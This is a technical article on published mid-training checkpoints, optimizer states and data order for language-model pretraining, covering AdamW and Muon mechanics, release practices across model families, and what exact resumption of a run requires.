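# Published mid-training checkpoints and optimizer states: resuming, finishing and extending a pretraining run

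## What a training run saves and what developers publish

A checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights at one moment of training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in most current models, that determine how the model responds to text, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Most developers who share a model share only the finished checkpoint. A smaller group also publishes intermediate checkpoints from before the end of pretraining. A few add the optimizer state (running averages that the training software keeps with the weights) or the data order (the exact sequence of the training text).

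Researchers want these extra files because they let an outsider replay part of a run, start a second continuation from the same point, finish the training, or extend it with new data. The files also raise a policy question, because many safeguards and some rules apply only to the finished weights, and an intermediate checkpoint lacks whatever the developer added in the last stages of training.

### One training step

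Training text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software compares this guess with the token that really follows. The penalty for a bad guess is the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct token)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. The software averages the loss over a large batch of tokens and then computes the gradient, which tells it, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. In the simplest version of training, each weight then moves a small distance the other way:

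new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and wastes computation if it is too low.

In real runs, an optimizer uses the gradients to compute each weight update. One batch gives only a noisy estimate of the right direction, so Adam, the best-known optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and computes the update from those. These averages are the optimizer state, and they usually take up more disk space than the weights.

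Pythia is a suite of 16 small models that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built for studying how language models learn. According to the model card for *pythia-12b*, each model trained for 143,000 steps with batches of 2,097,152 tokens, or just under 300 billion tokens in total. The learning rate for the largest model peaked at 0.00012, and EleutherAI lowered it to a tenth of that over the run.

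Nearly every developer changes the learning rate on a planned schedule. The rate climbs during a short warm-up, and towards the end of the run the developer lowers it towards zero, which is called annealing (or "decay", or "cooldown"). Some schedules hold the rate flat for most of the time in between. Annealing lowers the loss quickly but makes the model harder to train further, so anyone who continues training from a checkpoint needs to know whether it was saved before or after annealing.

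Engineers count the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and estimate the total as 6 × active parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, that gives roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP. The formula counts only active parameters because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Such a model may have hundreds of billions of weights and still use about as much computation per token as a fairly small one.

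### What a checkpoint is for, and what it holds

Developers save checkpoints mainly because long runs get interrupted. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) are unusually frank about this in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, which covers Apertus 1.5, a pair of open models led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. They divide the run into segments, one for each job on the shared machine. The longest stage of the 70-billion-parameter model took 65 segments over 463 hours, or about seven hours per segment. For roughly two weeks, another project needed the whole machine, and the Apertus team trained at night and on weekends. Start-up, saving and loading checkpoints, and stalls before failures reduced this model's training speed to about 30% below nominal.

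Developers can also go back to a saved checkpoint if a later stage goes wrong. The team discarded its first attempt at the opening stage of the 8B model because the learning rate was twice what it should have been and the launch scripts had silently left out part of the English, mathematics and code data. Old checkpoints are also useful for testing settings. To choose a learning rate for the 70B model, the team took a checkpoint of the previous Apertus generation from before its cooldown, restored the saved optimizer state, and tried several rates. Tens of billions of tokens were enough to get a reliable answer for a run of two trillion.

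To continue a run exactly as if it had never stopped, the software needs the whole training state:

- the weights;
- the optimizer state;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the position in the data, so that the model neither skips text nor reads it twice;
- the state of the random-number generator, which governs shuffling and similar choices.

Training software routinely saves much of this. AI2 (the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle) documents one function in its training library that saves weights and optimizer state together, and another that loads them back, onto a different number of machines if necessary.

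The file that the public downloads often differs from the one the training run saved. Most users want a model in the format of Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models, and that format is meant for running and fine-tuning. In practice, developers don't convert the optimizer states, which remain in the developer's own format. Conversion can lose other things too. Xu and colleagues found that their conversion script had dropped a setting for position embeddings, which made the converted checkpoints score worse than the originals and accounted for part of an apparent decline in the model.

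### The stages of a run

"Pretraining" used to mean one long pass over a large body of text, but it now usually has several parts. Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the chip maker AMD, is a clear example of the common sequence. The model has 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes its pretraining stages as follows.

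Pretraining proper used 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, which the model read in windows of about 4,000 tokens. Mid-training then used about 100 billion tokens of science and reasoning material, in several variants of the mixture. The team trained a model on each variant and averaged the models' weights, a technique called souping. Long-context extension then widened the window to 64,000 tokens and produced the "base" model. Post-training turned this base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, then preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

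The late stages are short. Mid-training added about 1.4% to Instella-MoE's token count, and the proportions are similar for AI2's OLMo 2 models. According to the readme of AI2's *OLMo* repository, the 7B model was first trained on about four trillion tokens of mostly web text. AI2 then trained it on 50 billion tokens of high-quality text in three separate runs, each starting from the same point but using a different data order, and averaged the results. The 13B model had a first stage of five trillion tokens, followed by three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The published configuration files fetch the last checkpoint of the first stage and start training from it, so an outsider with enough hardware can repeat the final stage of an OLMo 2 model without repeating the first.

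Stage names only roughly indicate what data a model was trained on. The Apertus 1.5 cooldown counts as pretraining, but it included about 3 billion tokens formatted as instructions and answers. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* model card, most releases labeled "base model" already include instruction data, annealing or early alignment work. Someone who wants a model without any of these has to look for an earlier checkpoint.

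A training run can also start from the finished weights of an earlier model. Apertus 1.5 starts where Apertus 1.0 ended, after 15 trillion tokens, and adds about 4 trillion for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger, with images and audio in the mix. The finished Apertus 1.0 weights are therefore, in effect, an intermediate checkpoint of Apertus 1.5.

### How much developers publish

Releases fall roughly into four levels: final weights only, one checkpoint per stage, many intermediate weights, and the full training state with the data order.

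Developers still normally publish only the final weights. Liu and colleagues count GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the strong recent open-weight models, and observe that the developers of most such models don't disclose, or only partly document, the training text and the complete recipe. A recipient can run and fine-tune the model, but can't work out from the final weights what they were a trillion tokens earlier in training.

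Publishing one checkpoint per stage takes a developer little extra work, since the files already exist. AMD released six for Instella-MoE, from the end of pretraining to the final reasoning model, and the model card of AMD's *Instella MoE 16B A3B SFT* also lists the training recipe and data mixtures. According to gmagazine's *AMD Releases Instella-MoE-16B-A3B*, the weights are under a ResearchRAIL licence that limits commercial use, and the training code is under the permissive MIT licence.

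Arcee AI, an American company, published fewer checkpoints of a much larger model, Trinity Large, which has about 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. The first checkpoint, TrueBase, was saved after 10 trillion tokens, before any annealing or instruction data. The second, Base, comes after the full 17 trillion tokens and mid-training, and the third is a lightly post-trained chat model. By the usual formula, training TrueBase took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to three fifths of the pretraining total. TrueBase already answers 78% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and 80% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Arcee AI gives the learning rates used after warm-up, which anyone continuing the run would want, but lists neither optimizer states nor a data order on the card.

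Researchers can use intermediate weights to study how a model learns. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model. They cover the untrained model at step 0, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, when the model changes fastest, and then every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. All the models read the same data in the same order, except for a second set of eight trained on a deduplicated version, and EleutherAI provides tools to rebuild that order. AI2 offers OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The LLM360 project also published many intermediate weights for Amber, a 7B model, and Crystal, a related model oriented toward code.

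In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used such collections to compare the order in which models learn skills. They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models, including Amber, Pythia, OLMo 2 and the 7B version of OLMo 3, on 91 small tasks such as copying a word or turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The tasks became solvable in much the same order in every family, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models. This agreement held when "solvable" meant reaching a fixed accuracy, but vanished when they measured each model against its own best score. The study needed intermediate checkpoints but no optimizer states, which may be part of why so few developers publish optimizer states.

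Developers rarely release a run's training state, and most of these releases are incomplete. The best-known large example is BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters from the international research collaboration BigScience (2022). Its RAIL licence permits free use except for a list of harmful applications. BigScience's *bloom-optimizer-states* repository holds 2.51 terabytes of training files from step 95,000, the same step as the public model. PromptLayer's *bloom-intermediate* page describes a series of weights from step 5,000 to step 93,000. The newer *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* is a group of models for testing whether filtering pretraining data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Its developers published checkpoints with optimizer states expressly so that others could study the states and train the models further.

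The table compares the main releases. "None listed" means that the developer mentions no such file in the release documentation, but one may still exist.

| Level | Release | Size | Length of training | Checkpoints | Optimizer state | Data order | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per stage | Instella-MoE | 16B (2.8B active) | 7.1T tokens, then about 100B of mid-training | 6 | None listed | Data mixtures only | ResearchRAIL, according to gmagazine |
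| One per stage | Trinity Large | 398B (13B active) | 17T tokens | 3, the earliest at 10T | None listed | None listed | Apache 2.0 (TrueBase) |
| Many weights | Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B tokens | 154 per model | On request | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Many weights | OLMo 1 | 7B | 2.5T tokens | Many, as revisions | A user's request, open in March 2025 | Public | Apache 2.0 |
| Many weights | OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | 4T, 4T and 5T tokens in the first stage | At least every 1,000 steps | None listed | Data files, settings and seeds | Apache 2.0 (1B) |
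| Many weights | Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | 19T and 17T tokens, including Apertus 1.0 | "Major" ones, plus one per post-training stage | None listed | Dataset versions and code | Apache 2.0 with an acceptable-use policy |
| Training state, in part | BLOOM | 176B | 95,000 steps | Steps 5,000 to 93,000 | One, at step 95,000 | None listed | BLOOM RAIL 1.0 |

No row has both a public optimizer state and a public data order. The OLMo 2 entry may understate what is public, since AI2 offers those checkpoints in its own format as well as Hugging Face's, and its current library saves optimizer states with the weights by default. A 2024 version of the readme for AI2's *OLMo* links to a data-order file for each OLMo 1 model.

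Most of the releases here use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly anything, including commercial use and further training. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page also requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept an acceptable-use policy before they can download anything. Xu and colleagues place the intermediate checkpoints on branches of the gated repositories, so the same requirements apply to them. Arcee AI describes no comparable policy on the TrueBase card and warns only that the model is "not aligned for safety" and that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing power.

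### What "open source" requires

People have disagreed about whether a release of final weights should be called "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, has the best claim to settle the question. Software is open source when people receive it in the form a programmer would choose for changing it, which is the source code. A trained model has no obvious equivalent, because developers can change the weights but learn little from them about how they were produced.

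Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* lists what the "preferred form" for modification must include. Developers have to provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only in an example under parameters, which "might include" checkpoints from key stages of training and the final optimizer state. A developer who supplies the data information, the code and the finished weights therefore meets the definition without publishing any earlier checkpoints.

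The Open Source Initiative asked for more in an earlier draft, version 0.0.6, which said the model parameters "should include" the same two items "where applicable". Version 1.0 gives them only as examples. The draft's wording still allowed exceptions, and its checklist of required components listed the parameters without mentioning checkpoints separately. But a developer who had saved intermediate checkpoints would have had to explain leaving them out.

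The final wording is easier to satisfy and closer to what developers do, but it fits poorly with the idea of a preferred form. Finished weights are enough for light fine-tuning, but someone who wants to change a model deeply, say by training it on a trillion tokens in a new language, would rather have a checkpoint from before annealing, with its optimizer state. Version 1.0 doesn't help that person much. The only optimizer state it mentions is the final one, and it asks for enough information about the data to rebuild a similar system, which costs far more than continuing an existing one. It doesn't name the data order, although its requirement to publish training code with "arguments and settings" could cover the random seeds that determine the order.

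### Files that outsiders had to ask for

A release also has to stay available, and the public record for optimizer states is patchy. BLOOM's were uploaded because a user, mayank31398, asked for the original training files in the Hugging Face discussion *Finetuning BLOOM 175-B*. The public version had a different layout, and the user wrote that having the optimizer "would be really helpful". A project member uploaded about 2.3 terabytes of files in response and offered checkpoints from earlier steps to anyone who needed them. Another contributor, stas, later added a link to the model card so that people could find the intermediate weights.

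EleutherAI said in a 2024 readme that it had all Pythia checkpoints in the format of its training software but did not distribute them at scale, because optimizer states are large and it expected little demand. Researchers could request them by email.

From the available record, the request to AI2 appears to have gone less smoothly. On 13 February 2025, a user opened issue 796 in the allenai/OLMo repository on GitHub, titled "Optimizer and trainer states for OLMo-7B (Feb. 2024)". The user wanted the files to continue pretraining the model, which was then a year old. AI2 had built its reputation on publishing everything about how it trains its models. In March the issue was still open, with seven comments. AI2 has since marked the repository as out of date and no longer active, and directs visitors to its newer library.

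Weights can go missing too. According to a note on AlphaNeural's *OLMo 7B* page, which reposts AI2's model card, a few of the intermediate revisions "were lost due to an error". During its project, the Apertus team lost parts of its prepared training text to an automatic deletion policy on the cluster, and recovered them only because it had kept the scripts that produced every dataset.

A lost or unsaved checkpoint is harder to recover than a lost dataset. When AI2 wanted to offer more detail on the first phase of its 1B model, it loaded the original starting weights and trained again, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. AI2 notes in the card for *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training* that the results "aren't identical to the original run", because large training jobs are not fully deterministic. It points users who want to compare the two runs to the checkpoints that both collections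 contain, at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000. That suggests the original 1B collection on Hugging Face has only about one checkpoint per 10,000 steps in this early phase, although the readme promises one per 1,000.

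## What the optimizer state adds

An outsider who plans a long continuation loses very little without the optimizer state, at least under the settings common for language models. This is because of how AdamW, the usual optimizer, computes each step.

### Two running averages

AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a habit engineers call weight decay. Write g for one weight's gradient on the current batch. The software first updates that weight's two averages, m and v:

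m = β₁ × (previous m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (previous v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

The settings β₁ and β₂ are numbers just below 1, and the closer they are to 1, the more slowly the averages forget. Both averages start at zero, so in the first steps of a run they are too small. The software corrects for this at step t by dividing:

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

It then moves the weight w, using the learning rate η:

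new w = w − η × [ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λ × w ]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Without the λ term, these are the Adam equations given in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026).

The average m smooths out the noise between batches. If a weight's gradient is +0.001 on every batch, m̂ and √v̂ both settle at 0.001, so their ratio is 1 and the weight moves by the full learning rate at each step. If the gradient alternates between +0.001 and −0.001, the positive and negative values nearly cancel in m, while v is unchanged because it averages squares. With β₁ = 0.9, the weight moves by only about a twentieth of the learning rate at each step.

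The average v puts the updates to all weights on a common scale. If one weight's gradients are a hundred times larger than another's, its m̂ and √v̂ are both a hundred times larger, so the ratio m̂/√v̂ is the same for both weights. A single learning rate can therefore work for billions of weights whose gradients differ widely in size.

### Counting the bytes

Large runs use mixed precision. The model computes with 16-bit weights for speed, but the optimizer keeps a second copy of every weight in 32 bits because most updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. For example, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. At the peak learning rate of the largest Pythia model, a typical AdamW step moves a weight by about 0.00004, so a step added to a bfloat16 weight of 0.02 would be rounded away every time. The 32-bit copy accumulates these steps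 until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

The averages m and v also take 4 bytes each, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | 32B model | BLOOM (176B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 64 GB | 352 GB |
| Full-precision copy | 4 | 128 GB | 704 GB |
| m | 4 | 128 GB | 704 GB |
| v | 4 | 128 GB | 704 GB |
| Total | 14 | 448 GB | 2,464 GB |

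BLOOM's published training files take up 2.51 terabytes, within 2% of the calculated total. The uploader's figure of 2.3 terabytes is the same amount in the binary units that many file systems use. A developer who publishes such a checkpoint has to host seven times as much data as one who publishes only the 16-bit weights.

A download of 16-bit weights therefore usually lacks m, v and the full-precision copy of the weights. The missing copy does little harm, because the model computes with the rounded weights anyway and its loss at the restart is the same. The software makes a new 32-bit copy from the rounded weights.

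### Restarting from zero

Without the saved state, the optimizer restarts with m = 0, v = 0 and t = 1. After the first batch, bias correction makes m̂ equal to the gradient g and v̂ equal to g². The ratio m̂/√v̂ is then +1 or −1 for nearly every weight, so each of those weights moves by the full learning rate in a direction set by one noisy batch.

That makes the first step after a reset two and a half to five times the usual size. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdamW's updates in practice are typically 0.2 to 0.4 times the learning rate, because most of the noise has cancelled in m. The first step can be even larger if someone sets the averages to zero but lets the step counter run on from its old value, because the correction then does nothing. With β₂ = 0.999, the first step is then about three times the learning rate, and the steps keep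 growing for several more updates if the gradients stay the same.

The usual remedy is a short warm-up, so that the oversized steps come while the learning rate is still close to zero. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) compares runs with and without a warm-up, all of which continued training a 405-million-parameter model on new text with a fresh optimizer state. The model had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection. Some runs warmed up the learning rate over 0.5%, 1% or 2% of the planned steps, and another started at the full rate. Without a warm-up, the loss spiked briefly, both on a newer English collection and on German web text. After 50 billion tokens, all the runs had reached similar losses.

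The researchers attribute the spike to the combination of a fresh optimizer state, the sudden change of text and the high starting learning rate. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, but it suggests that even a clumsy restart does no lasting damage if enough training follows.

### A test with and without the old state

Ibrahim and his co-authors discarded the optimizer state in all their main experiments because open models rarely come with one. In an appendix, they tested whether this had hurt their results. They continued the same 405M model on 40 billion tokens of SlimPajama, the newer English collection, with and without the old optimizer state. In both runs, they raised the learning rate back to its original peak of 0.0003 and then began to lower it. The losses differed slightly at first but were similar by the end, and Ibrahim and his co-authors attributed the remaining difference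 to chance.

The equations explain why. Each step multiplies whatever is left of the old average by β, so after k steps the old state's share of the current average is β^k. The share halves every ln 2 / (−ln β) steps:

| β | Half-life in steps | Old share after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% | 0.004% |
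| 0.999 | 693 | 90% | 37% |

The model in the test used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so half of the old v was gone after 14 steps. The test ran for roughly 17,700 steps of about 2.3 million tokens each, or 40 billion tokens in total. The warm-up made the difference between the two runs even smaller. It lasted about 1,320 steps, 1% of the planned total, so the learning rate was only about 1% of its peak when half of the old v was gone, and the weights changed very little while the two runs still had different averages.

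The paper gives the same explanation and says that after 1,000 steps the old averages contribute less than 0.0044% of the current ones. This is true but far too loose a bound for the paper's own settings, since 0.95 to the power of 1,000 is about 5 × 10⁻²³. The figure of 0.0044% would fit β = 0.99. The paper's conclusion still holds, but the bound does not apply to a run with β₂ = 0.999, where more than a third of the old v remains after 1,000 steps.

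The test covered only one model size and one pair of runs, with a warm-up that favoured the reset. It didn't cover an outsider continuing a pre-anneal checkpoint at its full learning rate with no warm-up. As a precaution in that case, the outsider can first run about a hundred batches with the learning rate at zero. The averages m and v depend only on gradients, so they will fill up before the weights move. With Pythia's batch size, that would take about 210 million tokens, or 0.07% of the original run. The rebuilt averages won't match the lost ones exactly, because they come from different batches, but at β₂ = 0.95 they should be about the same size.

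### When the state is worth having

An exact replay of the original run needs the saved state, because even a tiny difference in one step changes every step after it.

The optimizer state also helps in very short continuations. One billion tokens is only about 440 steps at the batch size Ibrahim's team used, so their standard warm-up would still be under way when the run ended. Restoring the state gives a cleaner test of how the original run would have responded to a new data mixture or learning rate over so few steps. The Apertus team restored it even for much longer learning-rate tests.

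The state also keeps its influence for longer if the averages are slow. With β₂ = 0.999, a common default in training software, the old v still makes up a noticeable share of the average after two or three thousand steps. An average with β = 0.9999 would have a half-life of nearly 7,000 steps. A slow v isn't always an advantage, because if the new text produces gradients of a very different size, the step sizes stay tuned to the old text for thousands of steps.

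For most people who want to extend a model, then, the training settings are more useful than the optimizer state. The values of β₁ and β₂, the batch size and the learning rate fit on one line of a model card, and an outsider can use them to work out how long a missing state would affect the resumed run.

### Muon keeps less

Several developers have moved from AdamW to Muon, a 2024 optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Qu and her co-authors list Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, and GLM-4.5 among the models trained with Muon.

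Muon keeps one running total of past gradients for each matrix:

M = μ × (previous M) + G

G is the matrix of gradients, and μ is usually 0.95. A matrix like M stretches its inputs strongly in some directions and weakly in others, and the strengths are its singular values. Muon replaces M with a matrix O that has the same directions but singular values all close to 1, so that no few directions dominate the update. Computing O exactly would be slow. The software instead scales M down and applies a short polynomial five times, which changes each singular value x as follows:

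x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.2. The weights W then move much as they do in AdamW:

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √(longer side of the matrix) × O + λ × W)

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI added the scaling factor and the weight decay. The factor makes Muon's steps about the same size as AdamW's, so a developer can reuse a learning rate chosen for AdamW. In their tests, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. They used Muon to train Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published intermediate checkpoints.

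Muon has no v, so a full checkpoint needs about 10 bytes per parameter rather than 14, or 320 GB for a 32B model. In practice the saving is a little smaller, because developers still use AdamW for parts of the model such as the embeddings. *LoopTitan* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Muon for the attention and expert matrices and AdamW for everything else. The saved state of such a run comes from both optimizers, so an outsider needs to know which one handled which weights.

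A reset should also be gentler under Muon. With μ = 0.95, the old total has a half-life of 13.5 steps, the same as a fast AdamW average. Because Muon sets the singular values to about 1 whatever the size of M, the first step after a reset is no larger than usual, but its direction is noisier because it comes from a single batch.

### Switching optimizers

Someone who downloads a Muon-trained checkpoint may want to continue with AdamW, or the other way round. The saved state is of limited use for this, since a Muon state doesn't contain v, the second-moment estimate AdamW needs, for the matrices. But researchers worry more about the weights, because the two optimizers seem to leave different structures in them.

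The Moonlight report raised the problem of fine-tuning a model with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining. Liu's team trained two versions of the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, one with Muon and one with AdamW, and then fine-tuned each version with both optimizers on example conversations. On GSM8K, each version scored higher when the optimizers matched. The Muon-trained version scored 68.0% with Muon and 64.9% with AdamW, while the AdamW-trained version scored 64.6% with AdamW and 62.1% with Muon. On MMLU, however, the AdamW-trained version scored higher with Muon (55.3%) than with AdamW (52.0%). All four fine-tuning runs used the same starting learning rate, which may have suited some pairs of optimizers better than others.

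Qu and colleagues removed that weakness by trying a range of learning rates for each pair. They trained two 561M models on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. Both models still did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell to 71.6% of its starting value when they fine-tuned the Muon model with Muon, and to 73.9% with Adam. For the Adam model, the figures were 71.0% with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. The best learning rate was also lower for mismatched pairs.

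They explain the gap by the different kinds of solution each optimizer tends to find. On a simple regression problem with many exact solutions, they prove that a simplified Adam finds the one with the smallest maximum weight, while Muon finds the one with the smallest maximum singular value. Switching optimizers might then disturb what the model has learned. Consistent with this, the gap shrank when they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to them.

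These are fine-tuning experiments, but an outsider who continues pretraining trains the model on far more text, and that text is more like what the model has already seen. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) tested continued pretraining directly in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*. They trained 1.2B models on 24 billion tokens with seven mixtures of the two optimizers, from all AdamW to all Muon, choosing at random before each step which one to use. They then continued each model on the same kind of text with each of the seven mixtures. To isolate the effect of matching optimizers across the two stages, they subtracted the average effect of the optimizer used in each stage.

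Matched pairs had lower loss when all combinations used the same learning rate, but the advantage disappeared when the team tuned the rate for each combination. So a mismatch penalty in continued pretraining may come mostly from a badly chosen learning rate, which would also explain part of the Moonlight result.

In the same paper, Zhao and colleagues play down a result that is a warning about longer runs. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuning with Muon beat AdamW by an average of 1.4 points on the AdamW-trained model and 1.8 on the Muon-trained one. After 193 billion tokens, Muon's lead was 2.9 points on the Muon-trained model and had vanished on the AdamW-trained one, so the right choice of fine-tuning optimizer had begun to depend on the pretraining optimizer. They ran the continued-pretraining test only at the shorter length, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. AI2's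 OLMo 2 7B was trained on more than 500 tokens per parameter, and a result from lightly trained models may not carry over to it.

However, Zhao's group also fine-tuned six published models, with up to 14 billion parameters, that had been pretrained with AdamW on far more text. Muon gave slightly higher average scores on five of them. One of the five was Llama 2 7B, on which Qu's group had found Muon worse than Adam, scoring 57.4% against 61.7% on GSM8K. Qu's group fine-tuned on mathematics alone, while Zhao's used a broad mixture of tasks. Narrow data may make an optimizer mismatch more harmful, though the two setups also differ in other ways.

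*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to expect trouble with heavily trained models. Across almost 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, with models of 30M to 600M parameters, it measured how much each model learned from the fine-tuning data and how much it forgot of its pretraining data. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining data, the AdamW-trained models had the better balance of learning and forgetting. When the fine-tuning data was mathematical questions and answers, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. AdamW-trained models also consistently did better when fine-tuned with AdamW, while neither optimizer was reliably better for fine-tuning Muon-trained models.

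Some runs switch optimizers on purpose. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes pretraining runs of 15,000 steps that changed from Muon to AdamW between step 10,000 and step 14,000. All of them ended with lower loss than a run that used Muon throughout, though that run was a weak baseline because it kept its learning rate fixed and never annealed. Still, the switch did no visible harm, even though AdamW had to build its v for the matrices within the last few thousand steps.

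Anyone who changes optimizer should therefore expect to choose a new learning rate. In the LoopTitan experiments, the best peak learning rate for the same model was 0.0012 with AdamW and 0.0017 with Muon. A few short trial runs from the published checkpoint would be enough to find a suitable value, without the original developer's optimizer state.

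## Data order, exact replay and branching

An outsider can continue a run with just its weights and optimizer state. Repeating part of the run, or changing one thing in it and measuring the effect, also requires the original training text in its original order.

### From seed to batch

Developers shuffle their training text so that no batch comes from a single source. They can publish the shuffled order as a file, as AI2 did for OLMo 1, or they can publish only the seed, which is the starting number for the formula that generates the "random" numbers used in the shuffle. The same seed always produces the same shuffle.

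*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) describes how the training data was ordered for the first OLMo models. The software joins all the documents end to end with a marker after each one, cuts the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens, and shuffles the chunks the same way for every run. Anyone can use the released files to work out what each batch contained.

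The mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B is a good worked example, because a group at KTH in Stockholm reconstructed its order and reran the whole stage. According to Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, AI2's files for this stage hold 12,570,760 chunks of 4,096 tokens. The software numbers the chunks, shuffles the numbers once with seed 42, and takes the next 512 for each update of the weights. Counting from zero, update u uses these positions in the shuffled list:

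512 × (u − 1) to 512 × u − 1

Update 10,000, for example, uses positions 5,119,488 to 5,119,999. The stage ends after 23,852 updates, when it has used 97.1% of the list.

The data cursor is the run's current position in this list. To resume after update 10,000, the software only has to move to position 5,120,000. This position doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so someone with 16 GPUs can train on the same batches as AI2 did with 256.

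A seed reproduces the data order only if the list of files, their order, the chunk length and the shuffling algorithm also stay the same. Removing a single chunk changes the position of nearly all the others, even with the same seed. Banaei's group wanted to swap in its own text without moving the rest, so it calculated both AI2's original order and the order the software would produce for a new set of files. It then wrote 64 new files, placing each chunk where the software would read it at the right point in training.

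Training can also use random numbers for other purposes, such as dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. The random-number generator's state determines which numbers it produces next. A resumed run that restarts the generator from its seed will switch off different parts of the network than the original run did. OLMo 2 1B uses no dropout in this stage, so Banaei's group could start from AI2's checkpoint without restoring the generator's state.

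### What an exact resumption takes

Tian and colleagues, the developers of the mixture-of-experts project LoopTitan, tested whether an interrupted run can match an uninterrupted one exactly. Their checkpoints hold the whole training state, including the random-number state of every parallel process. On 22 October 2026, they trained a model for eight steps across 16 processes. They also trained it for four steps, stopped, reloaded the checkpoint and trained for four more. The two results were identical in all 103 blocks of weights and all 309 blocks of optimizer state. In a separate check with Muon, the losses for the 32 updates after a restart were identical to the last bit.

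Eight steps is a short test, but most mistakes in saving or loading would show up in the first step after the restart. An outsider usually faces a harder problem because their hardware and software also differ from those of the original run.

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In bfloat16, the representable numbers just above 256 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first gives a total of 258. Training software does many of its sums in 32 bits, where the errors are much smaller but still occur.

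A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of parts and combines them in a pattern that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run built for auditing, explains that the same operation can also compile to different machine instructions on different hardware, and that these instructions round differently. Many training frameworks have a deterministic mode, but it guarantees that a run will repeat only on the same type of machine.

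Engineers can remove these differences, but the computation becomes slower. *Verde* (2025) presents a library that performs common operations in a fixed order on any supported hardware. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed when developers rewrite GPU routines this way. It also lists DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model whose training software is deterministic from end to end.

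The software version can also change the loss. AI2's configuration file for the OLMo 2 1B stage sets the weight of a small extra loss term to 0.00001. Banaei's group found that the version of the training code it used ignores this setting and applies 0.0001. Someone who rebuilt the run from the configuration file alone would train with a different loss. The configuration stored in AI2's checkpoints doesn't record which version of the code produced them.

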